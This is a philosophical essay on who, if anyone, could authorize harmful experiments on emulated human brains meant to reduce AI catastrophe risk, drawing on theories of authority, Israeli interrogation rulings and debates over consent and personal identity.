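# Who May Authorize Harm to Emulated Research Subjects to Avert an AI Catastrophe

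## Emulated research subjects and the argument from catastrophe

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's thought and behaviour. No human emulation exists, and none is close. Philosophers write about emulations anyway, because an emulated person might be able to suffer and would be very easy to mistreat. An emulation would also make a convenient research subject, because a laboratory could copy, pause and alter it, and restart it from the same moment as often as it liked. Some people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have hoped that emulations could make AI safer. If they are right, but some of the experiments would hurt the emulated person, who, if anyone, could have the right to authorize them?

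### From a brain to a run

The usual plan for emulating a brain is to scan one brain's structure in detail and write software so faithful to it that the software has essentially the same internal causal structure. The bioethicist Anders Sandberg described the plan this way in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), and the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski quotes his description in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022).

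Scanning at that level of detail destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Technicians preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. So with present methods, the source person (the human whose brain the laboratory scans) would be dead before the emulation first ran.

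Running an emulation takes more than a map of the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on AI strategy, distinguishes scanning from functionalization, which means working out the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over hours and days. The slow changes are the harder part. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for them might think coherently but still drift away from the source person, much as someone changes over years of medication.

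Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

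Once an emulation works, a laboratory can store its complete condition at a given moment as a saved state. A run is one execution from a saved state, and many runs can start from the same state. Each would begin with the same memories and take itself to be the person who was there a moment ago. The laboratory could also delete the emulation or edit it, for example by removing a memory or making it more fearful. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that all this "confuses many ethical systems". Death is bad partly because it ends experience and identity permanently, but an emulation restored from a backup after being destroyed loses only what happened since the backup.

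The same features make the emulation very vulnerable. Anyone with access to the computer can erase or change it, and can copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski compares its position to that of a very small child, except that the emulation has an adult's mind and may never outgrow its dependence.

Emulations are attractive for research because an experimenter can start two runs from the same state and change one thing in one of them. Any difference between the runs then comes from that change, provided the software adds no randomness of its own. No study of living people can do this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scientists want emulations to see how perception, memory and decisions arise from neural circuits, and that clinicians want to use them to test neurological and psychiatric treatments quickly. Even psychiatric testing could involve harm, because a treatment for panic has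 to be tested on a subject who panics.

### How far the technology has come

The largest complete brain map is of a fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many, and they describe modelling one as out of reach. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It holds some 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them when the team that imaged it first released the data.

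Some computer models have as many neurons as a human brain, which can be misleading. One team ran 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than real time. But the team estimated the wiring from brain imaging in blocks three millimetres across, which is far too coarse to capture anyone's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues class such projects as feasibility studies.

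In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest, with simplified neurons, almost no learning, a handful of behaviours, and walking controllers that had learned by imitating real flies. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues then got a virtual fly body to walk using the connectome of a nematode worm, so walking is poor evidence that the software has reproduced a fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

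Then in November Stanford University launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the twin will be an AI model that learns from about 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people. This kind of imaging cannot pick out single neurons. By the definitions above, the twin would be a simulation, and it would not represent any particular person.

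Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, has guessed that the first human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars, if work on small brains succeeds. The memo's writer broadly agrees, but adds that Schons probably has in mind a generic brain that cannot learn, whereas the cases that matter here require emulating a particular person. AI could shorten the wait, but the writer expects human emulation to take a year or more even after AI matches people in all areas, because someone would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and slice a brain.

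### Whether an emulation could suffer

Nobody knows whether an emulation has the mental properties of the original brain. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg proposes that we assume an emulation has whatever "mental properties" the original brain had and give it the same protection. He offered the rule mainly for virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain. A laboratory should treat an emulated mouse as it would have to treat a real mouse, and by the same reasoning it should treat an emulated human as a human.

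The argument for assuming that emulations can feel is that being wrong would do much less harm than the opposite mistake. If emulations feel nothing, the rule needlessly prevents some research. If they do feel and we assume otherwise, a laboratory could torture thousands of people without recognizing that it was harming anyone. But following the rule could be difficult. Sandberg points out that where we may not withdraw life support from a sick human, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition either, and failed experiments could leave many emulated "patients" with no prospect of a cure.

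There are serious doubts about whether emulations could be conscious. Chomanski reports an argument from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, software that copies only the pattern of connections and firing might feel nothing. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* defends the opposite view, that the morally relevant features are computational and that emulations would clearly have moral standing.

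Sandberg's rule does not settle whether an emulation can suffer as its source person could. From here on, this report assumes that it can. If it can't, a laboratory needs no more permission to experiment on an emulation than to run a weather model, so the question of who may authorize harm does not arise.

### The argument from catastrophe

The defence of harmful experiments goes like this:

1. Emulations could help make advanced AI safe.
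2. Some of the experiments that this requires would harm the emulations.
3. The harm is smaller than the expected loss that the experiments would avert, where the expected loss is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by its probability.
4. So it is right to run the experiments.

Several hopes support the first premise. One is that an AI whose architecture mirrors our own would be easier to align, that is, to give goals that fit human values. Another is that many copies of a trusted person could do a lot of careful thinking at a dangerous moment. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, mention a stronger claim, that solving the alignment problem will inevitably involve moving human minds onto other substrates.

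The memo's writer tested these hopes and was unimpressed. Emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI systems. They would be a poor starting point for building anything smarter, and we could probably learn whatever they could teach us about human values more easily from humans and language models. They would also probably arrive too late. On this analysis, most of their value comes from a narrow scenario in which they greatly reduce the risk and a worldwide moratorium on AI gives them time to mature. That seems right, and it makes the first premise the weakest of the three today. But the scenario could still happen, and people living through a moratorium, with the danger fresh in their minds, would find the argument tempting.

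The best source for the second premise is Bradley and Saad (2025), *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, after AI disasters have led governments to ban more powerful conventional systems. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of trial and error before her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and another million or so before it becomes coherent. The safety measures that follow include confinement, surveillance and the modification of her goals. Bradley and Saad identify ten ethical challenges in this treatment and conclude that developers should delay such systems until these are resolved.

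Emma's case resembles the argument from catastrophe in two ways. Much of the harm could come before the experiment itself, while engineers are still getting the emulation to work, and the harmful steps are ordinary safety techniques that nobody chose out of cruelty. But the company hurts Emma to make her safe, because she is herself the possible danger. In the argument from catastrophe, the danger can be a different AI, and the emulated person may threaten no one.

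### One thousand runs

A hypothetical case helps in examining the third premise. A laboratory has an emulation of one source person and wants to run it 1,000 times, causing ten subjective hours of severe distress in each run. (A subjective hour is an hour as the emulation experiences it, regardless of the computer's speed.) The laboratory says the results would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

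The distress totals 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, though no single run includes more than ten hours of it. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in its probability averts 8 million deaths in expectation, or 800 for every hour of distress. If it would kill only a million people, the same cut averts 1,000 deaths, or one for every ten hours. Many people who are willing to do this kind of calculation would accept either exchange.

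They should worry about how hard it is to make the calculation count against the experiment. In the larger catastrophe, even if the laboratory has overstated its result a thousandfold, the experiment still averts 8,000 deaths in expectation, with little more than an hour of distress for each death averted. The ratio is the same if the estimate is correct but the laboratory asks for a million runs. When the stakes are this large, the third premise rules out almost nothing, and the conclusion depends on a probability that no one can measure.

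The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also generous. The memo contains a rough estimate that early investment in emulation would reduce the risk by 0.3 basis points, or 0.003 percentage points, per billion dollars. At that rate, a reduction of 0.1 points would cost over $30 billion. At the memo's prices, computing for the 1,000 runs would cost roughly $40 million to $160 million if they all ran at top speed. The comparison is loose, since investing early in a technology differs from experimenting with the finished thing. Still, the experiment in this case reduces risk far more per dollar than the one serious estimate suggests. The terms are deliberately favorable because if nobody could authorize the experiment under them, worse terms would be unlikely to change that.

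If the subject were a living human, people would ask about consent before any of these numbers. Informed consent is a voluntary agreement to take part in research, given by someone who is competent to decide, understands the purpose, procedure, risks and alternatives, and remains free to withdraw. An ethics board, which must approve such research before it starts, would normally insist on it. Here the source person could consent only before the scan, and the emulation could consent only once it was running.

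No published work seems to address who could authorize an experiment like this one. Bradley and Saad ask whether the treatment of an emulation is wrong, but not who would be entitled to decide on it. Chomanski comes closer, arguing that several competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority, but that argument concerns protection, not permission to harm. An answer therefore has to draw on arguments about other subjects, such as human volunteers or citizens whose government has declared an emergency. The argument from catastrophe does not help, because its premises compare a harm with a benefit without specifying who is to act.

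## The difference between a justified harm and an authorized one

If the laboratory's figures for its 1,000 runs are correct, it has a strong reason to run the experiment. That reason does not give its director the authority to order it, just as a good reason to operate on a patient does not entitle a bystander to perform the surgery.

### Reasons, excuses and permissions

A justification consists of the reasons that make an act permissible, whoever performs it. The laboratory would be claiming a lesser-evil justification. According to Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (2022), a person has this kind of justification when she can prevent a harm only by contravening rights, and the harm is great enough compared with the stringency of those rights. The usual example is a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one.

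Both conditions are harder for the laboratory to meet than its arithmetic suggests. If it could learn the same thing from ten runs, the other 990 prevent no further harm, and it has no lesser-evil justification for them. The harm averted must also be weighed against the subjects' right not to be tormented, and not only against their hours of distress. That right is about as stringent as rights get, so the ratio of deaths averted to hours of distress settles little until we know how many deaths must be averted to outweigh the right.

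Someone with an excuse, unlike someone with a justification, did the wrong thing but is less to blame for it, or not to blame at all. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* illustrates this with three drivers. One turns his trolley away from five people and towards three, and is justified. Another makes the same turn in poor light, miscounts, and hits six people, and is excused. A third kills people because of a fault he should have noticed when he inspected the controls, and is negligent. Likewise, a director who torments 1,000 runs may have an excuse if they relied on the best available evidence, which suggested that emulations feel nothing, but not if they never looked at the evidence. Even a good excuse affects only how we should treat the director, and gives nobody a reason to allow the next experiment.

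You have permission to do something when you have no duty not to do it. A justification can give you that permission, and so can authorization, in which someone entitled to decide permits you to act. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) compares authorization to consent, since both can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. You may drive my car for a silly reason if I lend it to you, but if I don't, a fairly good reason is still not enough.

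Legitimacy, finally, is the standing to make decisions that others ought to respect. It belongs to people and institutions, not to acts. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates it by asking why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, is entitled to set someone's bail conditions. Joe might be wiser than the magistrate and choose exactly the same conditions, and still nobody would have to follow them. (Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the way in which people exercise power and "authority" for their right to it. Here the word covers the right.)

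The 1,000-run case can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a junior researcher copies the saved state and runs the whole experiment on rented computers. Her calculation is right and her reasons are as good as the director's would have been, but no one entitled to authorize the experiment has done so. Now suppose instead that a properly appointed ethics board, with no stake in the result, reads the protocol and approves it without noticing that ten runs would have been enough. The board had the right to decide, but it approved more harm than the experiment needed.

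Even when an experiment is justified, it matters who decides whether to run it. The philosopher Helen Frowe holds that people must almost always act on their lesser-evil justifications, which could make the question of who decides seem like mere bureaucracy. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend the more common view that such justifications usually permit people to act without requiring them to. If they are right, someone must still choose whether to run a justified experiment. Even if Frowe is right, somebody has to judge whether the benefit is real and whether fewer runs would do, and these are the points on which a laboratory and its subject are most likely to disagree.

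### When the right to judge is part of the justification

Defining a justification as something that holds for an act "whoever performs it" works well for trolley cases but less well for criminal law. The legal philosopher Malcolm Thorburn argued in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority* (2008) that some legal justifications depend on who was entitled to judge the situation. A police officer who uses force to arrest a suspect can be justified even if the suspect turns out to be innocent, because the officer had the power to decide on the arrest and used it properly. On Thorburn's account, a court hearing this kind of defence checks that the defendant had the power to decide and stayed within it, rather than making the decision afresh, much as a court reviews a government agency's decision. Private citizens have some of this power too, largely because officials cannot reach every emergency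 in time.

That explanation of the citizen's power weakens the laboratory's case for acting without authorization. An experiment on an emulation takes months to plan, so there is time to ask someone. Even if her figures strongly supported the experiment, a director who went ahead alone could not claim that she had to make the decision herself.

One could fairly object that Thorburn's theory concerns the criminal law, and that an act can be morally right even when the law does not permit it. *The Internal Morality of Criminal Law* describes a homeless family who shelter in an empty building in winter and burn some furniture to keep warm. It is hard to believe that they act wrongly, but English law gives them no defence. The same work explains why the law normally allows killing in self-defence only when an attack is imminent. A more distant attack might never come, so requiring people to wait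 prevents some needless deaths, but it also makes criminals of a few people who acted rightly.

This reason for caution is even stronger in the laboratory, because the AI catastrophe might never happen and the experiment would only slightly change its probability. So the researcher who acts alone at night may be morally justified, but letting researchers act on their own judgment that they are justified may still be a bad idea.

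### Could anyone have authority over an emulation?

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of what gives one person authority over another in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Normativity of Law* calls its three parts the dependence, normal justification and pre-emption theses. The dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects. The normal justification thesis is that the usual way to show an authority is legitimate is to show that its subjects are likely to comply better with those reasons by following its directives than by trying to follow the reasons directly. A pilot, for example, does better by obeying air traffic control than by working out from the cockpit where all the other aircraft are. The pre-emption thesis is that the authority's directive then replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons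 rather than just adding to it.

Claiming authority is not enough to authorize a harm. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains that Raz's followers think an authority issues directives and claims legitimacy, and that claim can be false.

An authority over an emulation might pass this test even though being tormented is bad for the emulation. Raz's thesis does not require that obeying be good for you, because the reasons that apply to you include moral reasons. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and every run contributes equally to preventing it, each run averts 8,000 deaths in expectation. An emulated person who believed this might well think she ought to accept ten terrible hours. She would probably also be a poor judge of which experiments were worth doing, and would do better to rely on a body that knew more.

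I think this is the best case for an authority over emulations that Raz's thesis allows, but it depends on several conditions. The body must be better than the emulation at estimating the benefit, which is doubtful if its estimate comes from the laboratory. The emulation's reasons to suffer must also be strong enough to amount to a duty, since a directive can't help her fulfil a duty she does not have. Many people think that undergoing severe suffering for strangers is admirable but optional. Raz later added that authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Whether to suffer for others seems to be a matter where deciding for oneself is more important.

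A more basic difficulty is that Raz's thesis is about directives, which tell people what to do, and the laboratory can start the run without the emulation doing anything. An ethics board that approves the experiment addresses the laboratory. It could easily have authority over the laboratory in Raz's sense, because researchers who defer to a good board will probably hurt fewer people without good reason than researchers who trust their own judgment. That authority would explain why researchers should obey the board when it forbids an experiment, but not how the board's approval could take away the emulation's claim against being hurt.

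Raz's critics would give the emulation a further defence. According to *The Normativity of Law*, Stephen Darwall and Scott Hershovitz accept pre-emption but dispute the normal justification thesis. Darwall objects, roughly, that you don't gain a right to demand that I follow your instructions just because I would do better by following them. I might save more for retirement by obeying a financial adviser and still not owe the adviser obedience.

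### Permission from people who are not harmed

Lazar also denies that competence creates a right to power. In his view, the right people must exercise it, and the right people to govern are those the governed have authorized through democratic processes. He reasons that one person's power over others threatens their equality and their control over their shared lives. If the power depends on their authorization, they regain some control over the person who holds it.

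This works because the people who grant the power are the people subject to it. In the 1,000-run case, they would be different people. Human voters could authorize the laboratory, and their vote might settle which laboratory does the work and who pays for it. But the emulation would have no more control over the laboratory after the vote than before.

Two parts of Lazar's view are more favourable to the laboratory. He accepts that a good enough end could override the lack of authorization, but only if nothing less objectionable would achieve something comparable, and even then something regrettable would remain. He also thinks that when someone uses power for good reasons but without authorization, the person affected often has no valid complaint, whereas the wider community does. That seems plausible for a correct decision about bail but much less so for ten hours of torment, and Lazar says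 only that it is *often* true. This view also assumes that we know who belongs to the community, and if emulations do, they share its complaint.

War is the closest real case of authorizing harm to outsiders, since soldiers kill foreigners who never voted for the soldiers' government. In *Authorization and the Morality of War* (2016), Lazar argued that fighting without your community's authorization counts morally against the war, and that having it lets soldiers act on reasons that belong to the community's members. Some wars could therefore be proportionate only if an authorized army fought them. By analogy, a laboratory acting on behalf of a threatened humanity might have weightier reasons than one acting for itself.

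People can only pass on permissions they have. If someone attacks me, I can authorize you to use force on my behalf, because I could have used it myself. I can't authorize you to take my neighbour's kidney, however badly I need one. The emulation in the 1,000-run case is like the neighbour, because it threatens nobody.

Jonathan Parry, in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (2017), discusses the more general objection that a government cannot create permissions to kill that individuals lack, because the morality of war is just the morality of individuals harming one another. He thinks this objection may dismiss authority too quickly, and that authority could still matter in a more limited way. One such role seems easy to defend in the laboratory's case. If experiments that need outside approval are less often mistaken, we have a reason to require approval, even if approval alone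 does not remove any of the subject's rights. Outside approval may then be necessary for the experiment but not sufficient.

### The Israeli judgment on interrogation

Courts have considered something like the argument from catastrophe in cases about torture. The usual scenario is a "ticking bomb", in which officials hold a prisoner who knows where a bomb is but will not reveal it. In 1987 an Israeli commission led by former Supreme Court justice Moshe Landau endorsed "a moderate measure of physical pressure" in interrogations by the Shin Bet, the country's internal security service. It relied on the necessity defence, in which someone who has already broken the law argues that doing so was the only way to prevent a greater harm.

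On 6 September 1999 the Supreme Court of Israel, ruling on petitions from the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and others, prohibited several interrogation methods then in use, including violent shaking and painful positions. The judges accepted that an interrogator who faced prosecution might plead necessity, and that the danger could count as imminent even if a bomb would not explode for days or weeks. But they held that this defence did not give interrogators the power to use force. They reasoned that necessity concerns how one person reacts to an unforeseen event, so it cannot support general instructions issued beforehand. The state would need legislation to give interrogators that power.

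This distinction badly weakens the laboratory's case. An interrogator can at least claim to have reacted to an unforeseen event, but the laboratory has a protocol, a budget and a schedule of 1,000 runs. If the judges are right, necessity could at most give an individual a defence at trial, and planning to rely on it would mean planning to break the law.

The distinction has not held up well in practice. The Jerusalem Post's *Rights group accuses Shin Bet watchdog of whitewashing torture of Palestinians* reported in November 2026 that Israeli authorities reject all allegations of torture, but admit to "enhanced" interrogation in ticking-bomb cases and say the High Court authorizes it. (The Supreme Court sits as the High Court in such cases.) That is close to the reading the judges rejected in 1999. The Public Committee had collected replies to 37 of its complaints since 2016. In 11, the Justice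 Ministry office that oversees the Shin Bet acknowledged the harsh methods and found that ticking-bomb circumstances justified them.

*Report Accuses Israeli Interrogators of Torturing Palestinians* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case from the same research. Interrogators questioned a lawyer known as TB for 552 hours over about 27 days, an average of 20 hours a day. The office declined to recommend a criminal investigation because superiors had authorized the interrogations and the interrogators had followed procedure. The Public Committee is an advocacy group and emphasizes that its cases are not a representative sample. Still, the officials' own explanations show how a possible defence after the act can turn into an approval before it.

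### Would a warrant be better?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that if officials are going to torture people in emergencies anyway, they should have to get a warrant from a judge first. The warrant would list the permitted methods and provide a record for holding people to account. Under a similar scheme for emulations, the laboratory would show a judge its evidence, and the judge would cap the number of runs and the hours of distress and require complete records.

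The records alone would be very useful. The Public Committee told The Jerusalem Post that supervisors have been able to watch some Shin Bet interrogations on a video feed since 2018, but that the service refuses to keep the footage, so there is nothing to check conflicting accounts against. An emulation with a complaint would be in a worse position, because a laboratory could delete it as well as the recording.

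Richard Posner, a federal judge, replied to Dershowitz in a 2002 review. He thought officials should use torture if nothing else would stop a nuclear bomb in Times Square, but he opposed writing rules for it. He argued that officials would test the limits of the rules, and that torture would become routine once there was a regular procedure for it. He preferred to keep the prohibition and accept that people would break it in extreme cases, though acting outside the law in the hope of later approval has its own dangers.

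Approval also changes how the work feels to those who do it. *The enhanced interrogator* examines the memoirs and interviews of James Mitchell, a psychologist who interrogated prisoners for the CIA. Mitchell had trouble sleeping after the agency asked him to take part. He found the methods more acceptable partly because they were "lawful, authorized and carefully monitored". A technician starting run 700 would take the same comfort from a warrant, whether or not the experiment was justified.

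The Israeli record doesn't settle the dispute. Dershowitz could point out that harsh interrogation spread there without any judge approving it in advance. Posner could answer that it spread through procedures and official reviews, and that another procedure might not have helped. Hürriyet Daily News' *Report accuses Israel of using torture to secure Palestinian convictions* gives Posner some support, reporting the Public Committee's finding that judges did not intervene when detainees complained of mistreatment in court.

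For emulations, Posner's worry seems the more serious one. An interrogation at least ends when the police find the bomb, but the risk of an AI catastrophe may never fall to zero. A successful experiment also usually leads to more experiments, and the first warrant for 1,000 runs would be the model for the second.

### Five tests for anyone who claims the right to decide

These arguments suggest five questions to put to any person or body that claims the right to authorize the experiment. An authority that answered all five satisfactorily could still approve something wrong, as the careful ethics board did.

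1. Standing: what entitles this person or body to decide about *this* emulation? Expertise is not enough, and neither is permission from people who had no right to harm the emulation themselves.
2. Competence: can it judge, better than the laboratory or the emulation, whether the experiment would work and whether fewer runs would do? It needs its own means of checking the laboratory's estimate.
3. Impartiality: would those who decide gain from the answer?
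4. Accountability to the subject: can the emulation find out who decided and why, and challenge the decision with some hope of success? Secret approval fails this test. So does a complaints office that nearly always sides with the institution. The Public Committee counted more than 1,680 complaints about Shin Bet interrogations between 2001 and 2024. The office recommended criminal investigations in five, and none led to an indictment. The office replies that it has issued reprimands or demanded changes to procedures in dozens of cases, but a reprimand does little for the person who complained.
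5. Power to stop the work: can it halt a run that is already under way? Lazar points out that people can withdraw authorization, as they can withdraw consent. That is worth little if withdrawal comes too late. On a computer that runs an emulation at 1,000 times the speed of a human brain, ten subjective hours pass in 36 seconds, so a committee that meets once a month could not stop anything.

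## Consent from the source person and from the emulation

Two people have an obvious claim to decide about an experiment on an emulation: the person whose brain the laboratory scanned and the emulation itself. In the 1,000-run case, the source person, Ruth, has read the protocol and believes the experiment would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Before the scan, she signs a form allowing all 1,000 runs. If her signature is enough, the laboratory doesn't need approval from any higher authority.

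### Ruth's argument

Ruth might defend her signature like this:

1. I may accept harm to myself for a good enough cause.
2. The emulation is me.
3. So I may accept harm to the emulation.

Most people would accept the first premise, within limits. We let people give a kidney to a stranger and let volunteers catch malaria in vaccine trials. Ten hours of severe distress is probably more than most ethics boards would allow, but suppose Ruth may accept it for herself.

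The second premise is harder. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested claims of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining that he is one of identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body, and two people wake up, each with Parfit's memories and character and believing that he is Parfit. If only one half had worked, we would say that he had survived, so it would be odd to say that he died because both halves worked. But he can't be both people, since they may move to different countries and never speak again, and neither is a better candidate. Parfit concluded that he would be neither, and that this would hardly matter, because he would still have what we care about in survival. He thought this was psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character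 that connect you to the person you were last year.

Ruth is in the same position, with 1,000 successors instead of two. The laboratory could stop run 1 after an hour and leave run 2 in distress for another nine, so the two runs are different subjects and cannot both be Ruth. At most one of the 1,000 runs can be Ruth in the strict sense, and since they all start from the same state, it is hard to see why it would be one run rather than another. The second premise is therefore false for at least 999 of the runs she signed for.

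Some philosophers would dispute this. Michael Cerullo, quoted in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, holds that identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. David Lewis argued in the 1970s that when a person divides in two, both of the resulting people existed all along and shared one body until the division. On Lewis's view, if the source person became 1,000 emulations, 1,000 people shared the body that signed the consent form. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the old one.

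Even if Ruth follows Parfit and says that strict identity doesn't matter, because the runs will have everything she cares about in survival, this only gives her a reason to care what happens to them. Caring about someone doesn't entitle you to decide for them. Parfit also argued that as the psychological connections between you and your later self weaken, harming that later self becomes more like harming another person, so great imprudence can be morally wrong and not just foolish. If he is right, even the first premise is less secure than it looks.

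### What Ruth expects to happen to her

One reason to let people make risky decisions about themselves is that they suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Whether Ruth would expect to suffer them depends on her views about identity.

Suppose the scan leaves the source person's brain intact, which present methods would not do, and she expects to wake up as the original or as any one of the 1,000 runs, with equal chance. Since every run is a subject, she would put her chance of being one at 99.9%. Someone certain of remaining the original would put it at zero, and could sign the same consent form as easily as she would sign for a stranger. Expectations differ just as widely if the scan destroys the brain. A person who expects to wake up as a run is certain she will be a subject, while a person who thinks the scan will end her life expects to feel nothing afterwards. People could hold any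 of these expectations while agreeing about every physical detail of the procedure.

The Ruth who expects to share the runs' fate seems like the right person to trust. But look at what happens as the laboratory asks for more runs:

| Runs | Ruth's chance of being a subject | Distress she expects | Total distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.09 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 9.99 hours | 10,000 hours |
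| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 10.00 hours | 10,000,000 hours |

Going from 1,000 runs to a million adds about 36 seconds to the distress Ruth expects for herself and almost ten million hours to the total. She expects to be only one of the runs, however many there are, so her self-interest gives her little reason to ask whether fewer would do. If she instead expected to be all of the runs, she would count every hour as her own, and her self-interest would protect the runs properly. But a laboratory can't make its volunteers think that way, and it has some reason to prefer volunteers who don't.

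It might not have to look hard for them. A commenter in the online discussion *Superintelligence 18* predicted that some people would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what would happen to the copy, the obvious candidates being egoists who don't identify with their copies. The commenter was thinking of cheap labour, but the point is at least as good for painful research. The people most willing to sign would include many who expect someone else to do the suffering. (A researcher who offered her own brain would not be an exception.)

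### Binding your later self

If the second premise is true and each run is Ruth, then each run has Ruth's rights, including the right to leave. People can withdraw from a study after they sign up, so if a run asks to stop, Ruth is asking to stop. If the premise is false, Ruth has signed for somebody else. Either way, her signature can authorize the whole experiment only if she can bind her later self or has some other authority over the emulation.

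In medicine, people can bind their later selves with an advance directive, which gives instructions, usually about which treatments to refuse, for a time when they can no longer decide. In 1988 the philosopher Allen Buchanan considered whether a directive keeps its authority if dementia destroys so much of a patient's psychology that she is no longer the person who wrote it. He answered in part that such severe damage would normally leave a patient who was no longer a person at all, so nobody would be using the directive to control someone else. Ruth can't use that answer, because a working emulation has an adult's mind.

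The best-known dispute about directives concerns Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed very happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness. He argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should follow it even though she was now enjoying herself, because it expressed her view of what made her life as a whole good, and she could no longer form such views. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people who write directives often don't understand what their later lives will be like, and that doctors should give more weight to the patient as she is now. Both would probably tell the laboratory to listen to a run that asked to stop. Dworkin's argument requires the patient to have lost the capacity to judge her life as a whole, and the emulation still has that capacity.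 Dresser's worry about ignorance applies fully to Ruth, since nobody knows what it is like to wake up as software.

The laboratory might answer that by hour six the run will be too distressed to think clearly, so the consent Ruth signed while calm is better evidence of what she wants. Psychiatry has a similar arrangement called a Ulysses contract, in which a patient asks her doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she objects at the time. But a Ulysses contract protects the patient who signs it, and she can recover and be glad of it. The runs would suffer for other people's benefit, and if the laboratory deletes them after ten hours, they will never recover.

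Emulations make a better safeguard possible. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that earlier saved states of a digital mind could evaluate later changes to it, and approve or veto them after seeing the effects. The laboratory could start a run from a state saved before the experiment and show it a recording of hour six, whereas someone who writes an ordinary directive never sees how it turned out. This would be a good way to stop an experiment but a worse way to authorize one, because the run giving approval would be watching someone else suffer.

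### Parents and owners

Ruth's authority over the emulation may be like a parent's, but she fails a crucial condition for consenting on its behalf. The emulation exists because of her, and parents make serious decisions for children who never agreed to be born. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, uses this comparison to discuss "mindclones", or conscious software copies of people. Parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, and a review committee can consent for patients who have nobody else, so the article concludes that a responsible committee could consent to a mindclone's creation. But the article also requires whoever consents to have the patient's best interests in mind and not be mainly concerned with the experiment's success, and Ruth is signing so that the experiment can succeed.

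The law limits parents in much the same way. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a guardian who had taken a nine-year-old girl to hand out religious magazines in the street, the US Supreme Court said that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves, but not of their children before the children are old enough to choose for themselves. An emulation of an adult is old enough when it first wakes up, so even a good parent would need its consent.

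Ruth might reply that the runs have nothing to complain about, because they would never have existed without the experiment, and existing may be worth ten bad hours. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, answers a similar defence of creating AI servants by pointing out that you can wrong people without making them worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, wrongs her even if the meal does her no harm. Bales also uses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They shouldn't do it, even if the child's life would be better than nothing. The defence is weaker for the runs than for Kavka's child, who at least has a whole life in which to find something good.

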